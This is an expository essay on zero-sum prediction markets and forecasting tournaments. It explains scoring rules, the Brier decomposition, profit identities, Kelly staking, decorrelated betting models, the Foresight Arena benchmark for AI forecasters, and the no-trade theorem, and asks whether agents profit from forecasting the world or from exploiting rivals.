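# Do forecasting agents in zero-sum markets learn to exploit rivals instead of predicting the world?

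## What is a zero-sum forecasting contest, and what would it mean to exploit rivals?

A zero-sum forecasting contest rewards participants for their forecasts but keeps the total reward fixed, so one participant can gain only what others lose. The best-known kind is the prediction market, where people and programs trade contracts on events such as elections, interest rate changes or football matches. Another is the tournament that scores entrants against each other. In both, a participant can do well by understanding the world better or by understanding the other participants better. These skills overlap, and it is sometimes hard to tell which one produced a gain.

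Suppose a contract pays $1 if the challenger wins a mayoral election and nothing otherwise, and Ana buys one from Ben for 60 cents. If the challenger wins, Ben pays Ana $1, so she gains 40 cents and he loses 40. If the challenger loses, she loses 60 cents and he gains 60. Their results add up to zero either way, and so do their expected gains. If the challenger's true chance of winning is q, Ana's expected gain is q − 0.60 dollars and Ben's is 0.60 − q.

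Ana does not have to trust Ben to pay, because the money is put up in advance as collateral. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, each dollar of collateral creates one Yes share and one No share. When the market resolves, the winning share is worth $1 and the losing share is worth nothing. If one trader offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No, the offers add up to a dollar and the exchange matches them. Buying No at 40 cents is therefore the same bet as selling Yes at 60 cents.

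### Where the price comes from

Traders commonly read the market price of 60 cents as the market's probability that the challenger wins. The reasoning, according to *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026), is that a trader who believes the chance is exactly 60% expects to gain nothing by buying or selling at that price. This reading is convenient, but it does not mean that any particular trader believes the chance is 60%.

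Most large exchanges fill trades from an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell. In an example from Polymarket's *Prices & Orderbook*, the best offer to buy is 34 cents and the best offer to sell is 40, so the site displays the midpoint, 37, as a 37% chance. Traders may not be able to get that price. Someone who wants to trade immediately has to buy at 40 or sell at 34. A large buyer uses up the cheapest offers and moves on to more expensive ones, which pushes the price up. This movement of the price against the person trading is called price impact.

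The other design is an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and moves it by a fixed formula as people trade. The program keeps a count of the shares it has sold and charges each buyer the increase in a cost function of that count. In the logarithmic version, which the economist Robin Hanson introduced, the cost function is

C = b · ln(e^(Yes/b) + e^(No/b)),

where Yes and No are the shares sold so far and b sets how slowly the price moves. With b = 100 and a price of 60 cents, a trader who buys about 44 Yes shares pushes the price to 70 cents and pays about 65 cents a share on average.

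### What makes a forecast good

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1. A forecaster is calibrated if the events they put at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Someone who says 50% about every two-candidate race may be perfectly calibrated but has no resolution.

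A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The Brier score is (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If the challenger wins, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.16. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so higher is better. The same two forecasts score −0.22 and −0.51. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. If an event happens after a 1% forecast, the Brier score is 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. The logarithmic score is −4.6, and it falls without limit as the forecast approaches zero.

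Both are strictly proper. In the definition of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a rule is proper if a forecaster gets its best expected score by stating its true belief, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well. For the Brier score the proof takes one line, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, use to justify the scoring of their benchmark for AI forecasters. If the event has probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

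q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot affect the last term, and the first is zero only when p = q. If q is the forecaster's own belief, the same expression shows that the forecaster expects to score best by reporting that belief.

Some plausible-looking rules fail this test. Suppose a contest pays each entrant the probability it gave to what happened. An entrant who believes an event is 60% likely and reports a probability of p expects to receive 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p). This amount rises with p, so the entrant does best by reporting 100%.

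The Brier score mixes calibration and resolution, and the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate them. Sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Let w be a group's share of all forecasts, p its stated probability, f the frequency with which its events happened, and F the overall frequency. Then

average Brier score = F(1 − F) + Σ w(p − f)² − Σ w(f − F)².

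The first term is uncertainty, which depends only on the questions and is the same for every forecaster. The second is calibration error. The third is resolution, which is subtracted because it improves the score. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives this by applying the one-line proof within each group, which gives (p − f)² + f(1 − f), and then averaging across groups. The average of f(1 − f) equals F(1 − F) minus the spread of the group frequencies around F.

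A forecaster might give half of all races a probability of 80% and the other half 20%, when the events actually happen 70% and 30% of the time. Its Brier score would be 0.22, which is the uncertainty (0.25) plus the calibration error (0.01) minus the resolution (0.04). Someone who always says 50% would score worse, at 0.25. The overconfident forecaster does better because its resolution exceeds its calibration error, which is the condition for a useful forecast in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013). If it said 70% and 30% instead, it would score 0.21. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends this decomposition to strictly proper scores for events with any finite number of possible outcomes. From here on, accuracy means closeness to outcomes under a proper scoring rule, which reflects both calibration and resolution.

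Scoring can also make a contest zero-sum without any trading. If each entrant receives a relative score, equal to its own score minus the average score of its rivals, the relative scores add up to zero. Prizes for finishing first also make entrants compete for a fixed sum, though they can reward entrants for reporting forecasts that differ from what they believe.

### Best responses and equilibria

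In game theory, a best response is the strategy that earns the most against what rivals are actually doing. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which no one can gain by changing only their own.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how exploiting a rival differs from playing the equilibrium strategy. The equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random a third of the time, which breaks even on average against anybody. Against a rival who plays rock too often, the best response is to play paper every time. That earns more, but a rival who notices can beat it with scissors. To find such a response, an agent needs an opponent model, which is a representation, explicit or learned, of how its rivals will act. Unlike rock-paper-scissors, a forecasting contest is settled by a fact outside the game, such as a vote count, whatever strategies the traders choose.

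### Four ways to gain

Suppose the mayoral race also has an outsider whose contract trades at 5 cents. An agent could make money on this contract in four different ways.

The simplest source of profit is outcome knowledge. The agent has run a private poll, puts the outsider's chance at 10%, buys at 5 cents and holds the contract until the count. If the poll is right, it expects to make 5 cents per contract. The sellers may have made no systematic mistake and simply lacked the poll. *Trading and Electronic Markets* (Harris, 2015) calls people who trade this way informed traders. Some estimate what a contract is worth, while others only need to hear the news first, such as that the front-runner is about to withdraw.

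Bias correction requires no knowledge of this particular outsider. The agent has noticed that contracts trading at 5 cents pay out only 3% of the time, so it sells at 5 cents and waits for the count. It loses 95 cents whenever an outsider wins, but on average it makes 2 cents per contract. Harris doubts that professional investors stay systematically wrong in this way, since anyone who did could beat the market by doing the opposite of what their own analysis suggested. He allows that some behavioural biases may be exceptions.

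With order anticipation, an agent can profit without predicting the outcome. Suppose there is a televised debate on Thursday, and the agent expects the outsider's fans to get excited and push the price to 9 cents. It buys at 5 cents on Wednesday and sells to the fans at 9 on Friday. It gains 4 cents no matter who becomes mayor, even if it thinks the contract is worth 3 cents or has no opinion about the election. Harris calls this parasitic trading. His examples include front runners, who buy ahead of someone else's large order, and traders who anticipate what uninformed traders are about to do. The agent needs an edge in predicting the next price, which Gu and colleagues distinguish from an edge in predicting the outcome.

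In manipulation, the agent itself causes the price movement it profits from. For example, it could buy at 5 cents, push the price up by starting a rumour that the front-runner is ill or by posting large buy orders it intends to cancel, and then sell at 9 cents to the traders it misled. Harris notes that most jurisdictions outlaw this, but that enforcement is hard because prosecutors generally have to prove intent. Manipulation is also possible in a tournament without trading if entrants can see each other's forecasts and revise their own. An entrant could publish a misleading forecast for rivals to copy, then change it just before the deadline.

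### Why bias correction is ambiguous

Outcome knowledge is prediction of the world, while order anticipation and manipulation are about the rivals. Bias correction seems to be both prediction and exploitation. An agent that knows that longshots priced at 5% win 3% of the time profits from people who overpay for them, and it would lose that profit if they stopped. Its forecast of 3% is also closer to the truth than theirs. In Murphy's terms, the agent has removed a calibration error of (0.05 − 0.03)² = 0.0004 but has added no resolution, since it still cannot tell a strong longshot from a weak one.

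How the agent arrived at 3% also matters. One agent may have learned from past elections how often such outsiders win. Another may have learned only to subtract two points from whatever the crowd thinks of a longshot. While the crowd stays biased, the two make the same trades and profits. If the crowd corrects its bias and the price falls to 3 cents, the first agent stops trading. The second now forecasts 1%, which is less accurate than the market price, and keeps selling at a price that no longer offers any profit.

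Two tests help to sort out such cases. One is to replace the rivals with calibrated ones and see whether the agent still gains. The other is to ask the agent for its probabilities outside the market, where it can't see a price or earn a profit, and score them against outcomes with a proper scoring rule.

| Source of gain | Does it survive calibrated rivals? | Are the agent's probabilities good outside the market? |
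|---|---|---|
| Outcome knowledge | Yes | Yes |
| Bias correction | No, the price would already be 3 cents | Yes if it learned from outcomes, no if it only adjusts the crowd's price |
| Order anticipation | Mostly not, though calibrated rivals who react slowly are still predictable | Unknown, since it may have no view of the outcome |
| Manipulation | Not if the rivals stay calibrated when they meet rumours and fake orders | Possibly in private, but not the ones it publishes |

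An agent that knows something about outcomes passes the first test because calibrated rivals can still lack resolution. They might price every outsider at 5 cents and be right on average, while an agent with a good poll could still identify the outsiders with a real chance. An agent that fails the first test but passes the second has been making its money from rivals' errors, but it is still usable as a forecaster. An agent that fails both has learned mainly about its rivals.

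A manipulator might hold an excellent estimate in private and publish a false one, so it matters which probability the second test uses. A truthful predictor is a system that reports the probability it acts on, or the one it would give if nothing depended on the report.

### Where the sum is not quite zero

Real contests are only approximately zero-sum because fees take money out. Polymarket charges the taker, the trader who accepts a standing offer, a fee equal to the number of shares times a rate times p(1 − p), where p is the price. The fee is therefore largest at 50 cents. Under the schedule that applied until 20 November 2026, the rate for politics was 0.04, so a taker paid $1.00 on 100 shares at 50 cents and 19 cents on 100 shares at 5 cents. For the agent correcting the longshot bias, the fee would take 19 cents of an expected $2. Polymarket's *Maker Rebates* programme returns a share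 of the fees to traders whose standing offers others accept. The exchange can keep the rest, which makes the game slightly negative-sum for the traders as a group.

Subsidies can make a market positive-sum for traders, who can then all profit at the operator's expense. The operator of an automated market maker has to fund it in advance and may lose that money to the traders. In the logarithmic example with b = 100, the operator can lose at most about $69 if trading starts at even odds. In stock markets, all shareholders can gain when prices rise, so Harris treats stock trading as zero-sum only when one measures gains and losses against the market index, and as negative-sum once trading costs are included.

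Some people do not trade for profit. A building firm that would lose its city contracts if the outsider won might buy at 5 cents as insurance, and a fan might buy for fun. Harris calls such people utilitarian traders and argues that profit-seekers, who cannot all profit from one another, depend on their willingness to lose. Some utilitarian traders are also noise traders, whose orders carry no information about the outcome. Their trades are still zero-sum in money, apart from fees, but both sides may be content with them.

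Hedging can bias a price even when traders' beliefs are unbiased, so an agent that profits from a biased price may not be exploiting a rival's mistake. The building firm, for example, may agree that the outsider's chance is 3% and still pay 5 cents. Hedging also complicates the test with calibrated rivals. If the replacements include calibrated hedgers, an agent that only sells them insurance will keep its profit and seem to know something about the election. The replacements therefore have to be calibrated and trade only on their forecasts.

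## Does a trader profit from its own accuracy or from other people's errors?

A trader who holds a bet until the outcome can expect a profit only if the price is wrong, however good its own forecast is. Other people's errors are therefore always part of the answer. The trader's own accuracy matters less directly. The forecast decides which side the trader takes and, under most staking rules, how much it bets, and a rather bad forecast can still put it on the right side. (Traders who sell before the outcome need to forecast the next price instead.)

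### The accounting for a single bet

Let t be the true probability, q the price and p the trader's forecast. A contract bought at q gains t − q on average. Suppose the trader buys p − q contracts, so that it bets more the further its forecast lies from the price, and sells if p is below q. If the trade does not move the price, the expected profit is

(p − q)(t − q) = ½[(q − t)² − (p − t)² + (p − q)²].

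Writing p − t as (p − q) − (t − q) and expanding the square confirms this. The brackets contain the market's squared error minus the trader's squared error, plus their squared disagreement. The difference between the two errors is the trader's accuracy edge, which equals the market's expected Brier score minus the trader's. The squared disagreement is never negative, so it can outweigh a negative edge.

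Suppose the challenger's contract now costs 50 cents and the true chance is 60%. Ana puts the chance at 90%, and Carl correctly puts it at 60%. Ana's estimate is further from the truth than the market price is, with a squared error of 0.09 against 0.01. Yet her expected profit is ½(0.01 − 0.09 + 0.16) = 0.04 dollars, while Carl's is ½(0.01 − 0 + 0.01) = 0.01 dollars.

Ana earns four times as much only because she buys four times as many contracts, 0.4 against 0.1. Each contract has an expected profit of 10 cents for either of them, a return of 20%, and her risk is also four times his. Disagreeing with the price does not guarantee a profit. If the price had been right, at 60 cents, her error would have equalled her disagreement and her expected profit would have been zero. If the price had been 50 cents but the true chance 45%, she would have had an expected loss of 2 cents.

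Nobody observes t, but the identity also holds with the actual result, 0 or 1, in its place. One can therefore apply it to a record of settled bets to see how much of the profit came from accuracy and how much from disagreement.

The size of the stake matters most over many bets. Suppose a forecaster can buy ten contracts, all priced at 50 cents. Nine have a true chance of 45%, but the forecaster puts them at 51%. The tenth has a true chance of 90%, which the forecaster gets exactly right. On average, this forecaster is far more accurate than the market. If it buys one contract of each, it loses an average of 5 cents on each of the nine and gains an average of 40 cents on the tenth, for an expected loss of 5 cents overall. If it instead buys p − q contracts of each (its forecast minus the price), its expected loss on the nine is less than half a cent in total, and its expected gain on the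 tenth is 16 cents.

### What changes when the trade moves the price

The calculation so far let Ana buy everything at 50 cents. Suppose she trades instead with an automated market maker that raises its price by one cent for every hundredth of a contract it sells. She thinks the contract is worth 90 cents, so she keeps buying until the price reaches 90. She ends up with 0.4 of a contract, as before, but has paid 70 cents per contract on average for something worth 60. Her expected result is a loss of 0.04. In general,

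(p − q)(t − (p + q)/2) = ½[(q − t)² − (p − t)²].

Price impact costs the trader exactly ½(p − q)², which cancels the disagreement term and leaves an expected profit of half the trader's accuracy edge. Carl, who stops buying at 60 cents, expects to make half a cent. Ana makes the same half cent as the price climbs from 50 to 60 cents, then loses 4.5 cents on what she buys above 60.

The same forecast can make or lose 4 cents depending on how the market fills the order. On an order book, a small order in a busy market resembles the fixed-price case, but a large order in a thin market may cost even more than it would with the automated market maker.

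### Kelly betting

Accuracy also matters when a trader bets a large share of its wealth. Under the Kelly criterion, published by John Kelly in 1956, a bettor maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose a trader gives an event probability p and a yes contract costs q. With two outcomes and no fees, the trader can meet the criterion by spending a fraction p of its wealth on yes contracts and 1 − p on no contracts. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that this multiplies wealth by p/q if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it does not. When p exceeds q, the usual formula of spending (p − q)/(1 − q) on yes and keeping the rest in cash gives the same two results.

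The expected growth has a simple form in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability is from another. For two outcomes,

KL(t‖p) = t ln(t/p) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − p)).

This is the logarithmic score a forecaster gives up, on average, by reporting p when the truth is t. It is zero only when p = t. Taking the expected logarithm of the two multipliers gives

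expected log growth = KL(t‖q) − KL(t‖p),

the market's divergence from the truth minus the bettor's. Disagreement with the price earns nothing here. A full Kelly bettor has positive expected growth if and only if its forecast beats the price under the logarithmic score.

Ana's wealth is multiplied by 1.8 if the challenger wins and by 0.2 if not. Her expected log growth is 0.02 − 0.31 = −0.29, equivalent to losing a quarter of her wealth per bet. Carl's multipliers are 1.2 and 0.8, and his expected log growth is +0.02. Ana's expected wealth in dollars rises by 16% because she is on the right side, but she stakes so much that, over many bets, her losses shrink her wealth by more than her wins rebuild it.

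In the logarithmic automated market maker from the previous section, with b = 100 and a starting price of 50 cents, Ana pays about $161 for 220 contracts that are worth about $132, a loss of $29. Carl expects to gain $2. These amounts are their Kelly growth rates multiplied by 100, because the bettor receives the difference between two logarithmic scores under both Kelly betting and the market maker.

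Many bettors use fractional Kelly, staking only a fraction λ of what the Kelly formula prescribes. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this is identical to full Kelly betting on the blended forecast λp + (1 − λ)q, where p is the bettor's own forecast and q is the market price. With quarter Kelly, Ana would bet as if her forecast were 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50% = 60%, so she would place exactly Carl's bet and her wealth would grow as fast as his. With half Kelly, she would bet as if her forecast were 70% and roughly break even.

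### When an accuracy edge guarantees a profit

Gu and colleagues, whose paper the previous section cited on how traders read prices, generalize the identity for p − q contracts to any number of outcomes, any proper scoring rule and any pattern of price impact. Co-author Nicole Kagan works at Kalshi Research, part of an exchange that has an interest in accurate forecasters believing they can profit. Her affiliation matters more for the paper's trading results than for its theorems, which come with proofs.

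Every proper scoring rule has a convex function G behind it, from which one can recover the scores. For the Brier score G is essentially p², and for the logarithmic score it is the sum of p ln p over the outcomes. The "proper" bet is the difference between the slopes of G at the forecast and at the price, ∇G(p) − ∇G(q), where p and q now list the probabilities and prices of all the outcomes. For the Brier score this means buying contracts in proportion to p − q. For the logarithmic score it means buying in proportion to ln p − ln q. The expected profit is then

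score gap + Bregman divergence − liquidity loss.

The score gap is the forecaster's expected score minus the market's. The Bregman divergence is how far G lies above its tangent at the forecast, measured at the market price. It generalises the squared disagreement and is never negative. The liquidity loss is the extra money a trader pays because her own trade moves the price. If Ana places the logarithmic bet at fixed prices, her score gap is −0.29 and the divergence is 0.51, so her expected profit is 0.22. In an automated market maker built on the same scoring rule, the liquidity loss exactly cancels the divergence, so her expected profit is −0.29.

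So a forecaster with an accuracy edge will profit from proper betting as long as the divergence covers the liquidity loss. Gu and colleagues also prove that proper betting is essentially the only strategy with this guarantee. When a forecast is very close to the price, the true probabilities for which it beats the price are very nearly those on one side of a flat boundary through the price, and the proper bet gains on that same side. A bet in some other direction gains on one side of a different boundary, so for some true probabilities the forecaster beats the market but the bet loses money.

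"Essentially" covers a few harmless changes. A trader can scale all its bets up or down, add one contract of every outcome (which costs a dollar and pays a dollar), or depart from the proper bet in ways that vanish as the forecast approaches the price. With only two outcomes, the theorem requires only buying when p is above q and selling when it is below. It becomes restrictive with three or more, where the trader must also choose how to divide its money among them.

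Their counterexamples have three outcomes for this reason. In the one for Kelly betting, the numbers are:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Price | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| True probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Both the forecast and the price are very inaccurate, but the forecast has a slightly smaller squared error (0.92 against 0.98). A Kelly bettor with one dollar spends 64, 32 and 4 cents on the three contracts. Its contracts are worth 72 cents in total on average, so it loses an average of 28 cents. The Brier version of the proper bet would make money, mainly by selling the overpriced outcome A.

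Gu and colleagues reasonably blame the loss on Kelly bettors treating their forecast as the truth, but the example also depends on measuring accuracy with the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, this forecaster does worse than the market (−2.73 against the market's −2.09) because it gave only 4% to the most likely outcome. A forecaster that beats the market on the logarithmic score does expect a profit from full Kelly betting, because positive expected log growth implies positive expected profit. The example therefore shows that the staking rule has to match the score on which the forecaster is better, which is a narrower lesson than "accurate forecasters can lose with Kelly."

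Betting only on the largest disagreement with the market price fails more simply, because the forecaster may be wrong about that outcome. In one example, the forecaster thinks one contract is underpriced by 51 cents and another is overpriced by 50. A trader who bets only on the larger disagreement buys the first contract at 10 cents when it is worth 5, and misses the second, which is in fact overpriced by 79 cents.

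Bid–ask spreads make the guarantee harder to use. If the best bid is 34 cents and the best ask is 40, as in the earlier Polymarket example, a trader whose forecast falls between those prices should not trade. A trader with a forecast of 42% has to be more accurate than the 40-cent ask, rather than the displayed price of 37. Even without frictions, proper betting guarantees a profit to traders who are more accurate than the market, but less accurate traders can profit from it too. Some of the AI forecasters whose returns Gu and colleagues measured made money despite scoring below the market.

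### Training a model to disagree with the price

If disagreeing with the market can be profitable, one might train a model to do it. Hubáček, Šourek and Železný (2019), in *Exploiting sports-betting market using machine learning*, trained their model to reduce both its prediction error and its correlation with the bookmaker's odds, and reported higher profits. Hubáček and Šír (2020) worked out the theory in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*.

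The paper starts from the fact that a bookmaker has to quote a price on every match, while the bettor chooses a side afterwards. The bettor therefore only needs to know whether the price is too high or too low. In the paper's simplest illustration, the true value, the price and the bettor's estimate are three independent random numbers. The bettor's estimate contains no information, yet it picks the profitable side two times in three. This happens because the price is random too. When the price is low, the true value is probably higher, and so is any random estimate. A bettor who ignored its estimate and bought below 50 cents and sold above would be right three times in four. The example is therefore weak evidence that real bettors have an advantage.

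The argument about correlated errors is stronger. Suppose the true chance is 60% in every match, and the bookmaker prices half of them at 50 cents and half at 70, an error of 10 points each time. One model gives 45% when the price is 50 and 75% when the price is 70. Its errors are 15 points and have the same sign as the bookmaker's, so it always bets on the wrong side and loses an average of 10 cents a contract. Another model gives 90% when the price is 50 and 30% when the price is 70. Its errors are 30 points, but they have the opposite sign to the bookmaker's, so it always bets on the right side and gains an average of 10 cents a contract. Hubáček and Šír prove that, among unbiased models betting equal stakes, none is more profitable than one whose errors are perfectly negatively correlated with the market's. They call lowering this correlation "decorrelation".

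Their simulations separate the effect of correlation with the bookmaker from the effect of accuracy. They kept the forecasts' correlation with the true probabilities at 0.85 and raised the correlation with the bookmaker's prices from 0.85 to 0.95. The bettor still picked about 70% of winners, but it went from an average profit of 11% to an average loss of about 2%. Accuracy also affected profit, since a bettor whose forecasts had a 0.95 correlation with the true probabilities made more than 20% even while closely tracking the bookmaker.

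For a test on real odds they trained neural networks on player statistics from the NBA, the American basketball league, and bet on 9,093 games from the 2006 to 2014 seasons. The networks minimised

(p − x)² − γ(p − q)²,

where x is the result and γ sets the reward for disagreeing with the bookmaker. One staking strategy bet the same amount on every game that looked profitable. The other spread a budget across games to get the best ratio of expected return to risk. For networks that did not see the odds as an input, the results were as follows.

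| γ | Winners picked | Profit, risk-adjusted stakes (%) | Profit, equal stakes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.6% | 0.38 | −5.12 |
| 0.4 | 67.2% | 1.74 | −1.73 |
| 0.8 | 64.9% | 1.10 | −0.39 |
| 1 | 61.3% | −1.92 | −2.59 |

The bookmakers' favourites won about 69% of the games, so the profitable networks were worse than the bookmakers at picking winners. But the gains are small, and with equal stakes, decorrelation reduced the losses but did not overcome the bookmakers' margins of 2.5 to 4.5%. The reported standard errors come from ten training runs on the same games, so they measure variation between networks, not luck in the games' outcomes.

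The profit identity explains what γ does. At γ = 0 the network trains purely for accuracy. At γ = 1 the loss equals −2 times the profit from buying p − q contracts, plus a term the network cannot affect, so it trains purely for profit at fixed prices. Between these values, the forecast that minimises the loss exaggerates the gap between the true chance and the market price. With γ = 0.4 and a price of 50 cents, a network that knew the true chance was 60% would minimise its loss by reporting 67%. At γ = 1 it would report 100%, because its expected profit keeps rising with p. The pure profit objective did worst on new games, which suggests that it is a poor training signal even for making money, perhaps because it magnifies the noise in individual results.

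Hubáček and Šír also describe limits to decorrelation. If a model already has smaller errors than the market, pushing it away from the price can reduce its profits. If the market is more biased than the model, decorrelation usually does harm. It gains nothing under full Kelly betting, where growth depends only on how far the forecast and the price are from the truth. In their example, the true chance is 50%, the price is 30 cents and the forecast is 70%. Full Kelly growth is zero because the forecast and the price are equally far off. Yet a flat bet on the contract returns 67% on average, and half Kelly grows at about 9% a bet.

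The reason half Kelly does so well is that the average of 30% and 70% is 50%, which is the truth. This holds more generally, and it changes how one should describe the "bad" model. Moving the price a fraction λ of the way towards the forecast reduces its squared error by

2λ(p − q)(t − q) − λ²(p − q)².

If the trader's profit, (p − q)(t − q), is positive on average, some small λ makes the blend more accurate than the price. Otherwise, no positive λ does. A trader who profits from stakes of p − q at fixed prices therefore has a forecast that could improve the market's, even if it is less accurate on its own. If the stakes are equal instead, the same holds for moving the price a small fixed amount in the direction of each bet. Ana's best blend has λ = ¼ and gives 60%.

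So a trader that holds a bet to the outcome cannot profit, on average, from exploitation alone. It must have some information about how outcomes differ from prices. That information may still be about its rivals, as it was for the agent that learned to subtract two points from every longshot.

### The bookmaker's side of the bet

Whoever sets the price faces the same choice between accuracy and profit. Zhu, Soen and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning in Betting Markets*, model a bookmaker who believes the true chance is g and faces Kelly bettors whose average belief is m. If the bookmaker charges a for yes and 1 − a for no, its expected profit per dollar of the bettors' wealth is

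(g − a)(a − m) / (a(1 − a)).

A bookmaker expects to profit only if its price lies between its own belief and the bettors' average belief. If it believes an event is 60% likely and the bettors average 50%, it does best by setting a price of about 55 cents. To find that price, it needs to estimate both the probability of the event and what the bettors believe. If its belief matches the bettors' average, the most it can expect to make is zero, and its best price is the shared forecast, as in a prediction market.

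If the bookmaker can add a margin, it can profit even when the bettors are right on average. Zhu and colleagues consider a bookmaker who believes an event has a 50% chance of happening, and bettors split into two camps whose beliefs average 75% and 25%. The most profitable price for each side is between 63 and 71 cents, depending on how widely opinions vary within each camp. The bookmaker's profit grows as the bettors become more polarised, even though its view of the event is no better than their collective view. These profits are expected values calculated from the bookmaker's own belief, so a bookmaker who is badly wrong about the event could still lose money.

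### Scoring the edge without trading

A benchmark can avoid staking rules and score forecasts against the market price. In Foresight Arena, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov have AI agents submit encrypted probabilities for Polymarket questions, so that no agent can copy another before the deadline. The Alpha Score is the Brier score of the market price at the deadline minus the agent's Brier score, so an agent that repeats the price scores zero. If the price is 60 cents, the agent gives 80% and the event happens, the agent scores 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12.

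The expected Alpha Score is (q − t)² − (p − t)², twice what the agent would make from the linear automated market maker described above. Ana would score −0.08 and Carl +0.01. The formula has no disagreement term. The agent cannot affect the market's score, so it does best by reporting its belief.

Murphy's decomposition splits the score in two. The uncertainty term cancels, leaving

Alpha = (agent's resolution − market's resolution) + (market's calibration error − agent's calibration error).

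Nechepurenko and Shuvalov illustrate the split between resolution and calibration with simulated agents. One sorted events better than the market, with a resolution of 0.065 against 0.058, which more than made up for its slightly worse calibration. Another sorted events about as well as the market and gained mostly from better calibration.

An agent can earn a calibration gain by correcting its rivals' biases. The agent that lowers every 5% longshot to 3% does this, and its whole Alpha of 0.0004 is a calibration gain. But a resolution gain can also come from studying rivals, rather than from knowing more about the world. Suppose that contracts at 50 cents pay out 40% of the time if the price has just jumped and 60% of the time otherwise, in equal numbers. The market is calibrated at 50 cents. An agent that has only noticed that traders overreact can forecast 40% and 60%, and all of its gain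 will count as resolution. The split therefore shows how the forecasts improved on the price, but not what the agent learned in order to improve them.

Small edges also take many questions to detect. The variance of the Alpha Score for one forecast is 4t(1 − t)(p − q)², so larger disagreements make the score noisier. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that, with a typical disagreement of 15 points, an 80% chance of detecting an edge of 0.02 requires about 350 resolved questions, and an edge of 0.01 requires about 1,400. By the same formula, the longshot agent would need about 1,800 longshots.

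### Which staking rules reward accuracy

Here is what each rule gives Ana and Carl when the price is 50 cents and the true chance is 60%.

| Rule | Ana (90%) | Carl (60%) | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contract at a fixed price | +0.10 | +0.10 | Being on the right side |
| p − q contracts at a fixed price | +0.04 | +0.01 | Being on the right side, by as much as possible |
| Half Kelly (log growth) | −0.002 | +0.015 | Accuracy after averaging with the price |
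| Full Kelly (log growth) | −0.29 | +0.02 | Accuracy under the logarithmic score |
| Linear automated market maker, traded until its price equals the forecast | −0.04 | +0.005 | Accuracy under the Brier score |
| Alpha Score | −0.08 | +0.01 | Accuracy under the Brier score |

The rules that reward accuracy penalize exaggerated forecasts through price impact, large losses of wealth or the score itself, but small trades at fixed prices carry no such penalty. An agent that learns from the profits of one-contract trades has no reason to prefer a forecast of 60% to one of 90%, because both lead to the same trade. An agent rewarded for trading p − q contracts, where p is its forecast and q is the fixed price, does better with 90%, and better still with 100%. Either agent may learn a lot about which prices are wrong while its stated probabilities remain useless to anyone who takes them at face value.

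## When does it pay to predict other traders instead of the outcome?

Every profitable bet needs someone on the other side, and it is not obvious why that person would agree to it. If Ben offers to sell Ana a contract for 60 cents, his offer gives her reason to suspect that the contract is worth less. Among sufficiently rational traders, this suspicion can stop all trade. When trade does happen, an agent can profit from knowing why the others are trading, either in addition to knowing the outcome or instead of it.

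### Why rational traders would refuse to bet

In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) consider traders who have already made every trade that benefits all sides, such as buying insurance, and who then each receive private information. The traders may disagree about the outcome, but they agree on how likely each piece of information would be under each outcome. When they trade, it is common knowledge that everyone accepts the deal, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Under these conditions, no further trade can make anyone better off, and traders who dislike risk will not trade at all.

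The paper's example translates easily to the mayoral race. A hidden number from 1 to 5 is related to the result, with these joint probabilities:

| Number | Challenger wins | Challenger loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Ana learns only which of the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5} contains the number. Ben's groups are {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}. Somebody proposes a bet in which Ben pays Ana $1 if the challenger wins and Ana pays Ben $1 otherwise. The number is 3.

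Ana sees {3, 4} and puts the challenger's chance at two-thirds. Ben sees {2, 3} and puts it at one-third. If they act on these estimates, both accept the bet. Ana might also ask what she can learn from Ben's acceptance. On his own information, he would accept whether the number were 3 or 4, so she learns nothing and still bets.

Further steps of reasoning change the answer. If the number were 5, Ana would know it and refuse. So if Ben sees {4, 5} and Ana accepts, the number must be 4, which favours her three to one, and Ben should refuse. Ana can work this out too, so when she sees {3, 4}, Ben's acceptance rules out 4 and leaves 3, where the race is even. Her expected gain, which seemed to be 33 cents, is therefore zero, and a slight dislike of risk is enough to make her decline.

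In a zero-sum market where everyone starts from the same beliefs, every trader's average gain must be zero. Nobody accepts a bet they expect to lose, whatever they have learned, so no trader's average gain can be negative, and the gains must add up to zero. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* credits David Kreps (1977) and Jean Tirole (1982) with extending the no-trade result to traders who are indifferent to risk.

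Prices can still move in such a market. Milgrom and Stokey prove that the price change would carry enough information that each trader could ignore its own private signal. Neither private information nor a good model of the other traders would earn a trader anything.

People trade heavily on real exchanges, so at least one of the conditions must fail there. Some traders hedge or bet for fun, and others reason only one step ahead, as Ana did when she first considered Ben's acceptance. Some markets are also subsidised. To profit, an agent therefore has to find one of these sources of money and avoid traders who know more than it does.

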